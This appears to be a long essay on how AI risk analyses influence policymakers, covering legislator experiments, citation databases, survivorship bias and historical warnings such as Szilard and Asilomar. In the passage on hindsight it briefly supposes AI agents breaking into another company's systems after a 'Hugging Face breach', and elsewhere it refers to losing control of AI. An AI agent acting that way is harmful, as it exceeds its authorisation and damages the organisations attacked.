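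Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes research suggesting that lawmakers may engage less when the sender tells somebody else's story, perhaps because it seems inauthentic. The Schiffs' narratives did as well as fact sheets, even though their story about Robert Williams was somebody else's. A scenario like *AI 2027* is at a greater disadvantage because nobody has lived through it. But a researcher who left an AI company over safety can tell a personal story, and the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI for that reason.

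A climate experiment with a similar design measured policy commitments as well as interest. Local politicians in six Western countries received different invitations to a webinar on climate policy. Interest was higher when a climate scientist sent the invitation and when it stressed short-term benefits, but neither change led to more policy commitments. Only American officials reacted badly to the climate scientist, presumably because climate change divides the parties there. If AI is similar, a better email will get more officials to attend without changing what they do afterwards.

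AI may be becoming a partisan issue. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2025) surveyed 129 state legislators for *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which examines what turns a subject that had appeared bipartisan into a partisan one. The 2021 experiment found no difference between the parties, but it took place before most voters had used a chatbot and before AI companies had spent heavily on elections. A repeat in 2026 might well find a difference.

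No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested how officials respond to a warning about AI catastrophe. The Schiffs' stories were about a man police had already arrested and a rivalry already under way. It is unknown whether a legislator would respond the same way to a story about losing control of a future AI system.

### From tax reminders to AI risk

Most of these experiments asked officials for very little. The table compares what they asked with one of the AI bills before Congress.

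| Case | What officials would have to do | Likely cost to them | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hjort and colleagues | Send reminder letters to taxpayers | Low, and the letters may raise money | Several randomized trials |
| DellaVigna and colleagues | Keep using a message they had tested | Low | A trial on their own residents |
| Crowley and colleagues | Meet researchers about an existing priority | Staff time | Published research on children and families |
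| Schiff and Schiff | Click on a link or attend a webinar | A few minutes, or a webinar's length | Fact sheets or real events |
| SAFE AI Act | Put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on capabilities | A fight with a powerful industry, and possibly slower growth | Laboratory tests, a few incidents and disputed forecasts |

American cities kept only 27 percent of the messages they had helped to design and test, so there is little reason to expect a higher rate for costly laws based on forecasts. The figure from Brazil is probably also too high for AI, because a mayor can order a letter to be sent without anyone's approval, while a senator needs a majority to pass a law.

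The comparison may be too pessimistic. City employees said successful messages lapsed because their leaders had other priorities, and the wording of a parking fine doesn't affect elections. By the autumn of 2026, the White House and senators in both parties were paying attention to AI. An analysis of a subject that leaders already care about doesn't have to overcome indifference, though it will meet more organized opposition.

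Rigour may still matter in AI risk analyses, even though evidence had only a weak effect in American cities. Rewording a parking letter challenges nobody's beliefs, and Weiss and Bucuvalas found that the quality of research matters most when its results are unexpected. Officials may adopt a harmless letter without thinking about its evidence and still demand a great deal of evidence before they restrict an industry.

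The results from Brazil may apply best to decisions that one person can make. A chief executive could add a test to a company's safety framework almost as easily as a mayor could send a letter, and the White House told developers to hire outside auditors without waiting for Congress. But the mayors had an incentive that AI companies often lack, because reminder letters bring in revenue and a new safety test may delay a product.

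The experiments also didn't expose officials to opposing arguments. No second presenter told the Brazilian mayors that reminder letters were a waste of money, and no company emailed the American legislators to say the think tank was exaggerating. An official who reads an AI risk analysis, however, will usually hear from people who dispute it within days, often in person.

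## Citation data on which research reaches policy documents

Scholars count citations to measure how often research appears in policy documents in general, which an experiment on how a few hundred mayors responded to a briefing cannot show. Counting citations lets them cover millions of documents, including thousands about AI, but a citation shows only that the document's writer chose to name a paper.

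### How Overton links documents to research

Most recent studies use Overton, a commercial database launched in 2019. According to Szomszor and Overton's founder, Adie (2022), its software searches the websites of more than 30,000 organizations, including governments, think tanks, charities and intergovernmental organizations such as the World Bank. It collects their reports, white papers, clinical guidelines, parliamentary transcripts and legal documents.

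Overton defines a policy document as anything written mainly by or for policymakers. If a researcher's work has 20 "policy citations", most of them may therefore come from think tanks, which do not make policy.

The software looks for text that resembles a reference, picks out the title, source and year, and searches Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, for a match. If it finds one, it records the paper's DOI, a permanent identifier that most journal articles have. Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* that the system is set up to avoid false references, even if it misses some genuine ones. It works best on Western reference styles and misses more references in Japanese and Chinese documents.

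The database also grew from 2.7 million documents in June 2020 to 17.5 million in June 2025, so counts from different years are hard to compare.

### How rare policy citations are

Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, examined 18.3 million publications from 2010 to 2019 indexed in Web of Science, a large database of academic work. By June 2020, policy documents had cited 3.9 percent of them. The rate varied widely by field, publication type and age.

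| Publications | Share with at least one policy citation |
|---|---|
| All | 3.9% |
| Social sciences and humanities | 12.3% |
| Mathematics and computer science | 0.9% |
| Review articles | 8.1% |
| Conference papers | 0.4% |
| Published in 2010 | 6.5% |
| Published in 2019 | 0.8% |

Studies using Scopus, another citation index, found slightly higher overall figures. *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (2022) found 5 percent, and Overton's *Three things we've learned about policy citations* mentions another study that found 5.8 percent.

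AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, and policy documents had cited fewer than one in 200 conference papers, so even one policy citation is unusual for a technical paper on AI safety. Citations also take time to appear, so a 2025 analysis with none in 2026 may still be cited later. These figures predate ChatGPT, however, and governments have since written far more about AI, so the rate for AI papers is probably higher now.

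Most policy documents cite no research. Murat and colleagues found scholarly references in only 7.7 percent of the 17.5 million documents. The share was 4.7 percent for governments, 20.9 percent for intergovernmental organizations and 31 percent for think tanks. Documents about law and politics were among the least likely to cite research. These figures understate how much research officials use, because the software missed some references and some officials may have used research without citing it.

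Government documents that cite sources often cite other policy documents. In *Government policy documents across 185 countries largely cite Global North sources*, Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger (2026) studied 1.2 million government documents that had at least one reference. About 52 percent cited only policy sources, 24 percent cited only scholarly work and 24 percent cited both. Government agencies wrote 80 percent of the policy sources, while think tanks and other organizations outside government wrote 9 percent. An outside analysis may therefore have a better chance of reaching a ministry's documents if another government or an international body cites it first.

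### What predicts a citation

Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025) conducted the most detailed study of who gets cited, *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*. They used only the documents of intergovernmental organizations, which had directly cited 0.71 percent of papers published since 2015. They linked 230,737 of the cited papers to their authors and found three strong predictors of a citation.

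The share of papers these organizations had cited varied by journal. It was 67.5 percent for the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 24 percent for *Environmental Research Letters*, 6.9 percent for *Nature* and 4.2 percent for *Science*.

Papers that referred to work already cited in policy documents were also more likely to be cited in policy documents themselves. The chance of a policy citation was 0.25 percent for a paper with no such references and 30 percent for one with more than eight. This probably reflects subject matter, since a paper that cites many such studies is likely to be about something international organizations write about. Adding the same references to a paper on an unrelated subject would be unlikely to help.

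Papers were also more likely to be cited in policy documents if their authors had been cited there before. The chance was above 10 percent when at least one author already had eight or more policy-cited papers. Asatani and colleagues call this a Matthew effect, in which recognition brings more recognition, though an early success may itself have been partly luck.

International organizations cited papers from China, Japan and South Korea less often than expected from the number of papers those countries produced. The journal, the references and the authors' record together accounted for most of the differences between countries. When Asatani and colleagues allowed for these predictors, their predictions came within 10 percent of the actual count for 26 of the 40 most productive countries.

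They also report that 93.3 percent of papers are connected to a policy document through a chain of citations. This is little evidence that the research reaches policymakers, because the links can run in either direction. A paper that no official or policy author has heard of still counts as connected if it cites a paper cited in a policy document.

### Influential authors in climate modelling

Asatani and colleagues then asked whether well-connected scientists get more citations than others who write about the same topics. They grouped the cited papers into 23 fields and, within each, divided the credit for every paper equally among its authors. They ranked the authors by total credit and went down the list until they had accounted for 30 percent of the field's cited papers. In climate modelling this took only 258 people, or 0.62 percent of the 41,594 authors. They called these people "policy-influential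 scientists".

Researchers used software that compares the wording of abstracts to pair papers by influential climate scientists with very similar papers by others. The papers in each pair shared no authors and were published within a year of each other. Across 2,450 pairs, policy documents cited 50.1 percent of the influential scientists' papers and 28.1 percent of the others.

Asatani and colleagues identified the influential scientists by counting their policy-cited papers over much the same years, so the nearly doubled chance of a policy citation for those scientists' papers is partly a result of this selection, not of having a well-known author. If 1,000 scientists each published ten papers, and every paper had a 30 percent chance of a policy citation regardless of author, about ten of the scientists would have seven or more papers cited by luck alone. Anyone who labelled those ten "influential"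 would find that policy documents cited at least 70 percent of their papers and about 30 percent of everyone else's, even though the author made no difference.

The real bias is probably much smaller than in this example, because many of the 258 scientists published a lot and luck tends to even out over many papers. The finding about authors' earlier records also avoids the problem, since it uses past citations to predict later ones. But that comparison did not match papers by topic, so it can't separate the effect of an author's reputation from the effect of the subject.

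The gap may have other explanations, because two papers with similar abstracts can differ in quality, in journal, or in how useful they are to someone writing an assessment. For example, the influential scientists' papers more often used the standard climate models and emissions scenarios, while other scientists did more of the work on observation and monitoring. Asatani and colleagues also treated the 2,450 pairs as independent, but some of the influential scientists' papers appeared in several pairs, so the evidence is weaker than 2,450 independent pairs would provide.

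Of the 258 influential scientists, 97 had written for IPCC reports, and the study counts the IPCC among the intergovernmental organizations. Some of the citations are therefore likely to come from scientists citing their own or their colleagues' work. Scientists can influence governments by writing for the IPCC, but this is different from an official choosing a paper because of who wrote it.

Asatani and colleagues suggest that the gap "may arise from close relationships" with policymakers, but later state more firmly that scientists' professional stature increases the use of their work. The cautious version is easier to defend. They could test it by ranking scientists on their citations up to 2018 and comparing only papers published after that.

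The 28.1 percent figure may be the more useful one for people who write AI risk analyses. These papers had no influential authors, but policy documents cited them about 40 times as often as intergovernmental organizations cite the average paper. This ratio is rough because the two figures come from different samples. Still, writing on a topic that governments had already asked for advice about seems to have mattered far more than having a well-known author.

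### Why influence looks more dispersed in AI

In the field that Asatani and colleagues labelled "Data Science and AI", 3.5 percent of authors accounted for 30 percent of the cited papers, nearly six times the share of authors needed to reach 30 percent in climate modelling. Influence was still quite concentrated, since it would take 30 percent of authors if all had equal credit. The most-cited authors also had no clear central group that regularly wrote papers together.

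This may mean the field is open to newcomers. Climate scientists who write for the IPCC become known to the officials who use its reports. AI had no comparable body during the study period, which ended in 2023, so an unknown researcher with a good paper may have had a better chance than in climate modelling.

Or it may mean that hardly anyone in AI had much influence. Asatani and colleagues describe the field's presence in policy as more even but weaker. The category is also very broad. If it combines several subjects whose researchers seldom work together, each could have its own small elite, and the combined figure would not show this. The study does not separate research on AI risk from other AI research.

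The pattern may have changed since 2023. AI now has two international assessments, and work by people close to them may get cited more often, as happened with the IPCC. Repeating the study with documents from 2024 to 2026 would show whether the pattern has changed.

### What AI policy documents cite

Cabral and Salles-Filho (2024), in *Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development*, used Overton to find policy documents about AI and the research they cited. The number of documents had risen sharply since 2018, and the United States, the European Union and intergovernmental organizations published the most. The United States was also central to producing and funding the cited research, though China made a notable contribution. Most of the cited research came from high-impact journals such as *Nature* and *Science*.

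Officials may trust those journals more, or may hear about them more often. But the method also favours them, because Crossref has a record of every article in *Nature* and may have none of a report on a think tank's website. *Frontier AI Regulation* first appeared as a preprint, a paper posted online without going through a journal. arXiv, the best-known preprint server in AI, gets its DOIs from DataCite, a different registry, as the online record of the preprint by Murat and colleagues shows. If Overton's software searches only Crossref, it may miss references to papers that exist only on arXiv.

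Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later traced indirect routes as well, in *How does scientific research influence policymaking?* They collected nearly 10,000 AI policy documents and more than 1.6 million links between them and research articles. A route was direct if a policy document cited an article, and indirect if it cited another policy document that had cited the article. In a summary of their results, they report that about 6 percent of the routes were direct and 94 percent indirect. The intermediate document often came from an intergovernmental organization.

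The 94 percent figure exaggerates the importance of indirect influence. If a ministry cites one international report with 500 references, that citation creates up to 500 indirect routes, even if its staff read only the summary. The finding about intergovernmental organizations is more persuasive because it fits what Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger found about governments citing other policy documents.

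Both studies cover AI policy in general, including education, industry and privacy. No published study seems to have separately counted policy citations to research on AI safety or catastrophic risk.

### What a citation count misses

*AI 2027* shows how much a citation count can miss. It came out as a website, not in a journal, so software that looks for DOIs would probably find few or no policy citations to it. The vice president mentioned it on a podcast, which is not a policy document. Lord Pitkeathley named it in the House of Lords, and Overton collects parliamentary transcripts, but a spoken remark has no reference list. Someone could search Overton's full text for the title, but United Nations University's *Following research into the halls of power*, an account of testing Overton, warns that searches for short names return unrelated documents. "AI 2027" could easily match a government's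 AI plan for that year.

Books, forum posts and scenarios often have the same problem. Even when a document uses research, it may cite a news story or blog post about the work instead, which Overton's staff say is not unusual. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has nearly a thousand references, possibly more, including web pages by METR, OpenAI and Anthropic. A World Bank report from September 2025 credits a chart partly to the website of Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress. A search for citations to scholarly papers would miss this use of Epoch's work.

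Briefings and private meetings usually leave no public record. Outside groups also send regulators evidence in public comments, which *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines, and a regulator can take up a point from a comment without naming the commenter. The table shows what Overton would probably record in five cases where other evidence shows how people used an analysis.

| What happened | What Overton would probably record |
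|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order repeated a distinctive phrase from *Frontier AI Regulation* | Nothing, because the order does not cite the paper |
| RAND staff gave the White House draft text for the order | Nothing |
| Senator Cruz quoted a RAND paper as evidence that RAND wanted censorship | A citation, if the database includes his letter |
| The UN panel cited *Corrigibility* for a claim that hardly anyone disputes | A citation, if the software can identify the paper |
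| Google DeepMind used RAND's security levels in its safety framework | Nothing, because Overton does not cover AI companies' own policies |

The count would miss the three cases in which an analysis most clearly affected a rule or a company's policy. It might include the other two, one of which was symbolic use by an opponent. Five cases can't show how common such omissions are, but a study of medical guidelines suggests they are widespread.

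*From Evidence to Impact* (2026) examined diabetes treatment guidelines, which one would expect to be carefully referenced. It used software to compare the guidelines' text with their reference lists, and found many "hidden citations" (research credited in the text but missing from the list) and many "token citations" (research listed but never credited in the text). Experts tended to rate research with hidden citations as having more effect on patients and their carers, while research with token citations tended to be more famous among scientists.

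*Which kind of research papers influence policymaking* analysed nearly 150,000 articles and found that the strongest predictor of policy citations was how often other scholars had cited the paper. Papers covered in news and blogs also tended to have more policy citations, while those mentioned on the social network X tended to have fewer. If scholarly citations also predict policy citations in AI, a count of formal references may partly measure academic fame. But good research may attract both scholars and officials, so the link with scholarly citations does not show that officials cite papers for their prestige.

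### Are policy citations still worth counting?

Szomszor and Adie offer some evidence that policy citation counts reflect real influence. They compared Overton's data with a 2014 assessment of British universities, in which expert reviewers scored case studies of how research had affected the world outside academia. In some disciplines, research with more policy citations got higher scores. Overton's data also broadly agreed with what researchers had told their funders about their influence on policy.

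This evidence is partly circular. Universities often listed policy citations in their case studies as proof of impact, so reviewers who gave high marks to much-cited research may have been responding to the citations themselves. Still, a citation shows that a document's writers knew of the paper, which a download or press story does not.

Citation counts are most useful for comparing similar papers over the same period. They could show, for example, whether governments cite journal articles on loss of control more often than they did in 2022, but not whether *AI 2027* had more influence than *Frontier AI Regulation*, since neither had its main effects through citations. They are least useful for tracking AI companies' use of research, because a company can adopt a researcher's proposal in an internal document that outsiders never see.

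## Survivorship bias in lessons drawn from influential analyses

Most advice on how to write an influential report suffers from survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that succeeded. The people who give it notice what a few famous reports have in common and recommend it, without comparing those reports with ones that were ignored. Researchers can make this comparison for scholarly papers, because a database of papers includes those that no policy document has cited.

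### Selection on the outcome

Suppose researchers publish 200 AI risk analyses and governments adopt 20 of them. Sixteen of those 20 have a short summary for officials. An adviser who looks only at the 20 successes will see that 80 percent have a summary, and will probably tell every author to write one. But suppose 144 of the 180 ignored analyses, also 80 percent, have a summary. Governments then adopted 10 percent of the analyses with a summary (16 of 160) and 10 percent of those without one (4 of 40).

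The adviser knows what share of adopted analyses have a summary, but an author needs to know what share of analyses with a summary governments adopt. Calculating that requires counting the analyses that governments did not adopt. In the table, the 20 adopted analyses stay the same and only the ones that were not adopted change.

| Ignored analyses with a summary | Adoption rate with a summary | Adoption rate without one |
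|---|---|---|
| 72 of 180 | 18% (16 of 88) | 4% (4 of 112) |
| 144 of 180 | 10% (16 of 160) | 10% (4 of 40) |
| 171 of 180 | 9% (16 of 187) | 31% (4 of 13) |

Sixteen successes out of 20 are therefore consistent with summaries helping a great deal, making no difference or doing harm.

Political scientists call this mistake selection on the dependent variable, which is the outcome a study tries to explain. Geddes (1990) complained in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* that it was one of her field's most durable conventions. Graduate students learned in statistics courses that it was forbidden, but few remembered why.

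Geddes's main example was the claim that repressing workers helps poor countries grow. Scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which had all grown quickly while their governments controlled the unions. They had plausible explanations, for example that foreign investors prefer a docile workforce. Geddes scored a much larger set of developing countries from 1 (free unions and regular strikes) to 4 (illegal or wholly controlled unions, no strikes, or severe violence against workers), and compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for only 7 percent of the variation in growth, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. Her comparison left out everything else that affects growth, so she did not conclude that the theory was false. But scholars could not have established it by studying only countries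 that had grown quickly.

People can make the same mistake without choosing cases by their success. A specialist might study only East Asian countries because they are familiar, but those countries had grown much faster than most of the developing world, so the sample would consist mostly of successes. Among those countries alone, repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. Someone who studied only the AI risk analyses that a major newspaper had covered would have a similar problem, since press coverage is one of the ways analyses reach officials.

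Geddes also retested part of Theda Skocpol's theory of revolutions. Skocpol had argued, mainly from France, Russia and China, that military pressure from abroad helps to set off revolutions in countries with certain kinds of villages and landowners. Geddes took several Latin American countries that met those conditions and looked for revolutions within 20 years of a serious military defeat. Only Bolivia's revolution of 1952 fitted the theory. Two other revolutions happened without such a defeat, and seven defeats were not followed by a revolution.

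Research on AI policy windows needs a similar test, which would list incidents like the Hugging Face breach first and then count how many were followed by laws. Chatham House and *The Pre-Positioning Problem* instead use a few crises whose outcomes were already known.

A study's end date can also bias it. Albert Hirschman argued that inflation in Chile would come under control as rival groups learned that nobody was winning. His data ended in 1961, after two years of unusually low inflation, and prices soon began to rise quickly again. Anyone who declares the AI bills of 2026 a success or a failure this December could make the same mistake.

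### The undersampling of failure

Even researchers who want to include failures may have trouble finding them. The management scholar Jerker Denrell described this problem in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Companies that fail tend to close, and business books are mostly about companies that did well, so managers see a biased sample of what other managers have tried.

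Denrell showed that survivorship bias makes risky practices look better than they are. Suppose that cautious companies always get average results, while risky ones do either very well or very badly. The most successful companies will all be risky, even if taking risks doesn't improve results on average. According to Krakovsky (2004), the idea came to him at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker said these founders were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought that failing spectacularly would require the same qualities.

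Naming a year is a risk of this kind for an AI risk analysis. *AI 2027* has a year in its title, which probably helped it get attention. But other writers have also put dates on disasters, and an author whose date passes uneventfully may lose credibility and readers. If people remember the dated forecasts that caught on and forget the rest, naming a year will look like a better strategy than it is.

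Denrell told Krakovsky that people also describe the same behaviour differently once they know the result. They call a manager visionary if a gamble succeeds and reckless if it fails. Readers of AI risk analyses could easily use "prescient" and "alarmist" in the same way. An investigator who rates an analysis for boldness or clarity after learning what happened to it may be partly rating its success.

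Research on the "failure gap" suggests that the problem extends well beyond business. *New psychology research shows people consistently underestimate how often things go wrong* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) describes a series of studies with about 3,000 participants in total. They underestimated failure rates in more than 30 areas, including crime, health care and product returns. A search of about 2.4 million news articles found that journalists also under-reported failures relative to how often they happened. Participants made better estimates when the researchers showed them information that reflected the true rate. Most participants came from Western, educated populations, so the gap may be different elsewhere. None of the studies was about policy research, but think tanks have an obvious reason to publicize the reports that ministers quote and not mention those that were ignored.

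An analysis that survives more rounds of selection than others is not necessarily better or more worth imitating. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) built a simple mathematical model in which the average skill of survivors rises over the early rounds but can fall in later ones, partly because extreme success may owe more to luck than to skill.

### A false trade-off between arguments and connections

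Studying only successes can also make two helpful features look as if they conflict. Suppose that half of all AI risk analyses have a strong argument and half have a well-connected author, and that neither makes the other more likely. Suppose too that governments adopt any analysis with at least one of these advantages. Two hundred analyses would then divide like this:

| | Strong argument | Weak argument |
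|---|---|---|
| Connected author | 50, all adopted | 50, all adopted |
| Unconnected author | 50, all adopted | 50, all ignored |

Among all 200 analyses, those by connected and unconnected authors are equally likely to have a strong argument. Among the 150 that were adopted, every analysis by an unconnected author has a strong argument, but only half of those by connected authors do, because the unconnected authors' analyses with weak arguments were not adopted. Someone who saw only these 150 might wrongly conclude that well-connected people write weaker analyses, or that getting close to officials makes researchers careless.

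Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. It doesn't depend on the example's unrealistically high adoption rate. If governments adopted only one in ten of the analyses with either advantage, and still none of the rest, the shares would be the same.

Whether adopted analyses show a trade-off between strong arguments and connected authors depends on how the two advantages combine. If adoption required both, every adopted analysis would have both, and no trade-off would appear. There would also be no trade-off if each advantage doubled the chance of adoption, say from 5 percent with neither to 10 percent with one and 20 percent with both. If half of the analyses by connected authors and half of those by unconnected authors had strong arguments, two-thirds of the adopted analyses in each group would have them. A researcher who has only the successes can't tell which of these situations produced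 them.

Some advantages probably do substitute for each other. Weiss and Bucuvalas found that the officials they interviewed cared less about a study's methods when its results matched what they already believed. The officials had rated a varied set of studies, both useful and useless, so this finding does not suffer from survivorship bias. The bias would affect a comparison of *Frontier AI Regulation*, whose authors included staff of large AI companies, with a few successful papers by outsiders. If the outsiders' arguments looked stronger, that might only be because outsiders with weak arguments had been ignored.

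### Warnings that came true

The best-known attempts to learn from past warnings start with disasters. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, described noticing how often an investigation after a disaster turned up "an expert, who saw it coming but was ignored". This led him to write *Warnings* (2017) with R.P. Eddy about such people, whom they called Cassandras after the Trojan princess whose true prophecies nobody believed.

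Clarke and Eddy's book has seven case studies of accurate predictions, according to Shelf Awareness' *Warnings* (2017). One is about Ivor van Heerden, a scientist who warned that New Orleans's levees could not withstand a storm as strong as Hurricane Katrina. Another is about an accountant who warned that Bernard Madoff's investment fund would collapse. Clarke and Eddy used these cases to derive a "Cassandra Coefficient", which assesses the warning, the decision-makers, the person giving the warning and the critics. Garber's *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* (2017) counts 24 factors in the coefficient, including a danger that has never occurred before, officials who can't follow the technical evidence, and an expert with an off-putting personality. Clarke and Eddy meant readers to weigh the factors by judgement rather than add them up.

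They then applied the coefficient to seven possible future catastrophes, including advanced AI, with Eliezer Yudkowsky as the Cassandra. Yudkowsky's warnings fit several of the factors well, but so would many mistaken warnings, because people who are wrong can also be rude, technical and worried about something unprecedented. The factors might help explain why officials ignore a warning, but they can't identify true warnings unless the factors are less common among warnings that proved false.

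Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) makes this objection from a professional investor's experience. The book praises someone who foresaw the near-collapse of Citigroup in 2008, but the reviewer replies that thousands of similarly competent people warn about one company or another, and their good warnings look much like their bad ones. The reviewer also applied the book's coefficient to the Madoff case and concluded that it would have given the warnings fairly low priority. This is not a decisive test, because two people can apply the factors differently, but Madoff was one of the cases used to devise the method, so the method should do well on it.

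One comparison in Clarke and Eddy's book could have been more useful. In Japan, several people warned that coastal defences were too low for the largest tsunamis, and at least one of them persuaded the operators of a nuclear site to protect it adequately. This was close to an experiment, because similar warnings about the same danger had different results. But the only difference the reviewer could find there was that the successful person may have been more confident or louder.

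Clarke and Eddy did discuss a few failed warnings, including the one about the Y2K bug, which people feared would make computers fail on 1 January 2000. But that warning is hard to classify, because companies and governments spent years repairing their software before that date. It may have been right, and may look like a false alarm only because the repairs worked.

### Late lessons and false alarms

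In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a similar collection, *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, with 14 case studies of hazards such as asbestos. Each author had to say when the first credible scientific warning appeared and what regulators then did or failed to do. The concluding chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, used the answers to recommend how governments could act sooner.

In all 14 cases, officials had responded too little or too late to a real danger. The editors knew that this selection was one-sided and asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precautions, but received none they thought suitable. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for a second volume in 2013, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as overregulation or a false alarm. They counted a case as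 a false alarm only if a government had regulated the suspected danger and later evidence had shown with high confidence that the danger did not exist.

Only four of the 88 cases met both criteria. About a third of the 88 were real risks, including acid rain, and in another third scientists had not settled the question. Most of the others were alarms that had led to no regulation, or cases in which critics had considered only part of the danger. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are rare compared with neglected dangers, and that fear of false alarms should not stop governments from taking precautions.

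Hansen and Tickner refute many of the critics' examples, but they don't show how often precaution goes wrong. The 88 cases came mainly from a few authors who had collected them to make a point, and nobody knows how many precautionary rules there were in all. Hansen and Tickner's definition also excludes some harmful errors. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism persuaded many British parents not to vaccinate their children, but it doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine.

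One of the four, the American swine flu programme of 1976, is a useful case for studying what makes officials listen. Early that year a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a new strain of flu that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic, so experts had good reason to worry. The director of the Center for Disease Control wrote a memorandum that set out four options with their advantages and drawbacks, and recommended one. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, at a cost of $135 million. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had the vaccine and some died as a result.

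The memorandum had most of the qualities that studies of research use recommend. It was timely and relevant, came from a source the government trusted, and offered a choice of feasible actions. Its advice was bad, but a study of influential analyses would probably still count it among its best examples.

### Correcting for hindsight

People who look back at a disaster also tend to find more warnings than there really were. King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) reports that Christoph Meyer, a political scientist, kept hearing that officials had ignored excellent warnings, especially before the Rwandan genocide of 1994, and began to wonder whether the warnings had really been so plentiful and good.

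In *Warning about War*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) studied warnings before the conflicts in Rwanda, Darfur (2003), Georgia (2008) and Ukraine (2014). They examined how the American, British and German governments, the UN, the EU and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe responded to diplomats, intelligence analysts, journalists and charities. They treated a warning as an attempt to persuade, which might succeed with one official and fail with another.

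The chapter on Rwanda, *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019), re-examines the documents that earlier writers had cited as warnings. It distinguishes between an indication, such as a report of rising violence, and a warning, which tells readers what may happen, why it matters to them and what they could do. Most of the documents contained no warning, and they were more ambiguous than later accounts suggest. Meyer and his co-authors concluded that unpersuasive warnings had been as much of a problem as a lack of political will.

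The same could happen with AI. After the Hugging Face breach, anyone could search ten years of AI safety papers and find passages that seem to predict it. An investigator would have to decide from the text alone whether an official reading a passage in 2024 would have learned both that AI agents might soon break into another company's systems and what to do about it. Many passages would probably fail that test.

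*Warning about War* corrects for hindsight, but all four of its conflicts did happen, so it can't show how officials respond to false alarms. According to CORDIS's *Study investigates conflict prevention warnings*, the research project behind the book also covered places such as Estonia, where tensions did not lead to war, and found that a source's credibility and its personal relations with decision-makers both mattered.

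Researchers of intelligence agencies have mostly studied failures, such as Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie tried to correct this in a 2024 book they edited, whose 16 short case studies include successes. Proctor (2025), in *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, explains that the editors distinguish failures to detect a threat from failures to act on a warning. The cases generally support Erik Dahl's earlier finding that policymakers are more likely to prevent an attack after a specific warning about what will happen and when. But general warnings can help governments prepare. Warnings about hostile purchases of companies had led Norway to create the legal powers it later used to stop a Russian-linked buyer from acquiring an engine maker. *Frontier AI Regulation* is closer to a general warning. But the editors chose their cases by hand,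 so the book can't show how often either type of warning works.

The table sorts these studies by whether the danger was real and whether officials acted.

| | Officials acted | Officials did not act, or acted too late |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | Successes in Grønning and Stenslie's book | *Warnings*, *Late Lessons* |
| The danger was not real | Hansen and Tickner's four false alarms | Hansen and Tickner's unregulated alarms; otherwise rarely studied |

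Few people write about mistaken warnings that nobody acted on, though these may well be the most common kind. Without data on them, researchers cannot tell how far officials should trust a new warning that resembles an old one that came true. Warnings of AI catastrophe are even harder to judge, because nobody yet knows which analyses are correct and which are mistaken.

### Szilard and Asilomar

People worried about AI have also looked for earlier cases in which scientists saw a danger coming and reduced it. In 2015 Katja Grace studied two for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the first, the physicist Leo Szilard patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In the second, biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed on safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms.

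MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that people had cited Szilard as someone who predicted a disruptive technology and reduced its risks, and that Grace wanted to check whether this was true. She used primary and secondary sources and interviewed experts. In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) also asked how closely the biologists' situation resembled preparations for AI, including whether the danger was as new. This was more careful than repeating the success stories, but she studied Szilard and Asilomar because of their reputation for success, so her work could not show how many other scientists had tried something similar and failed.

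Szilard's life provides a partial comparison. In 1939 he helped draft the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that told President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible, and the government set up a committee on uranium. In July 1945 he organized a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender, but President Truman probably never saw it. Szilard was if anything better known within the government by then, so his expertise and reputation can't explain the difference. The letter had offered the government a new weapon, whereas the petition asked it to hold back a weapon it had spent $2 billion building.

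AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped to found, later tried a better approach. It first described the kind of case it wanted, in which people act early against a novel danger, then began listing cases that fitted, leaving the question of whether each effort had succeeded for later. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) compares the history of the atomic bomb to another traveller's account of a nearby country. He thinks such an account can alert people to dangers and strategies they would have missed, but warns against using it as a map.

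### Finding the analyses that nobody used

Superintelligence, *AI 2027* and the other well-known AI risk analyses are easy to list because people remember them. The ignored ones are harder to find for several reasons:

- Some are unpublished. Staff write memos inside companies and agencies, and researchers abandon drafts that their funders or employers dislike.
- Some have been forgotten. A web page disappears when a nonprofit closes, or a paper sits on a website that nobody links to.
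- Some only look ignored, because officials took an idea from them without giving credit.

A sample of published work can also leave out successes, because it favours analyses that influenced officials in public over those that did so in private. RAND's draft text for President Biden's executive order was probably more influential than most published papers, but no list of publications includes it.

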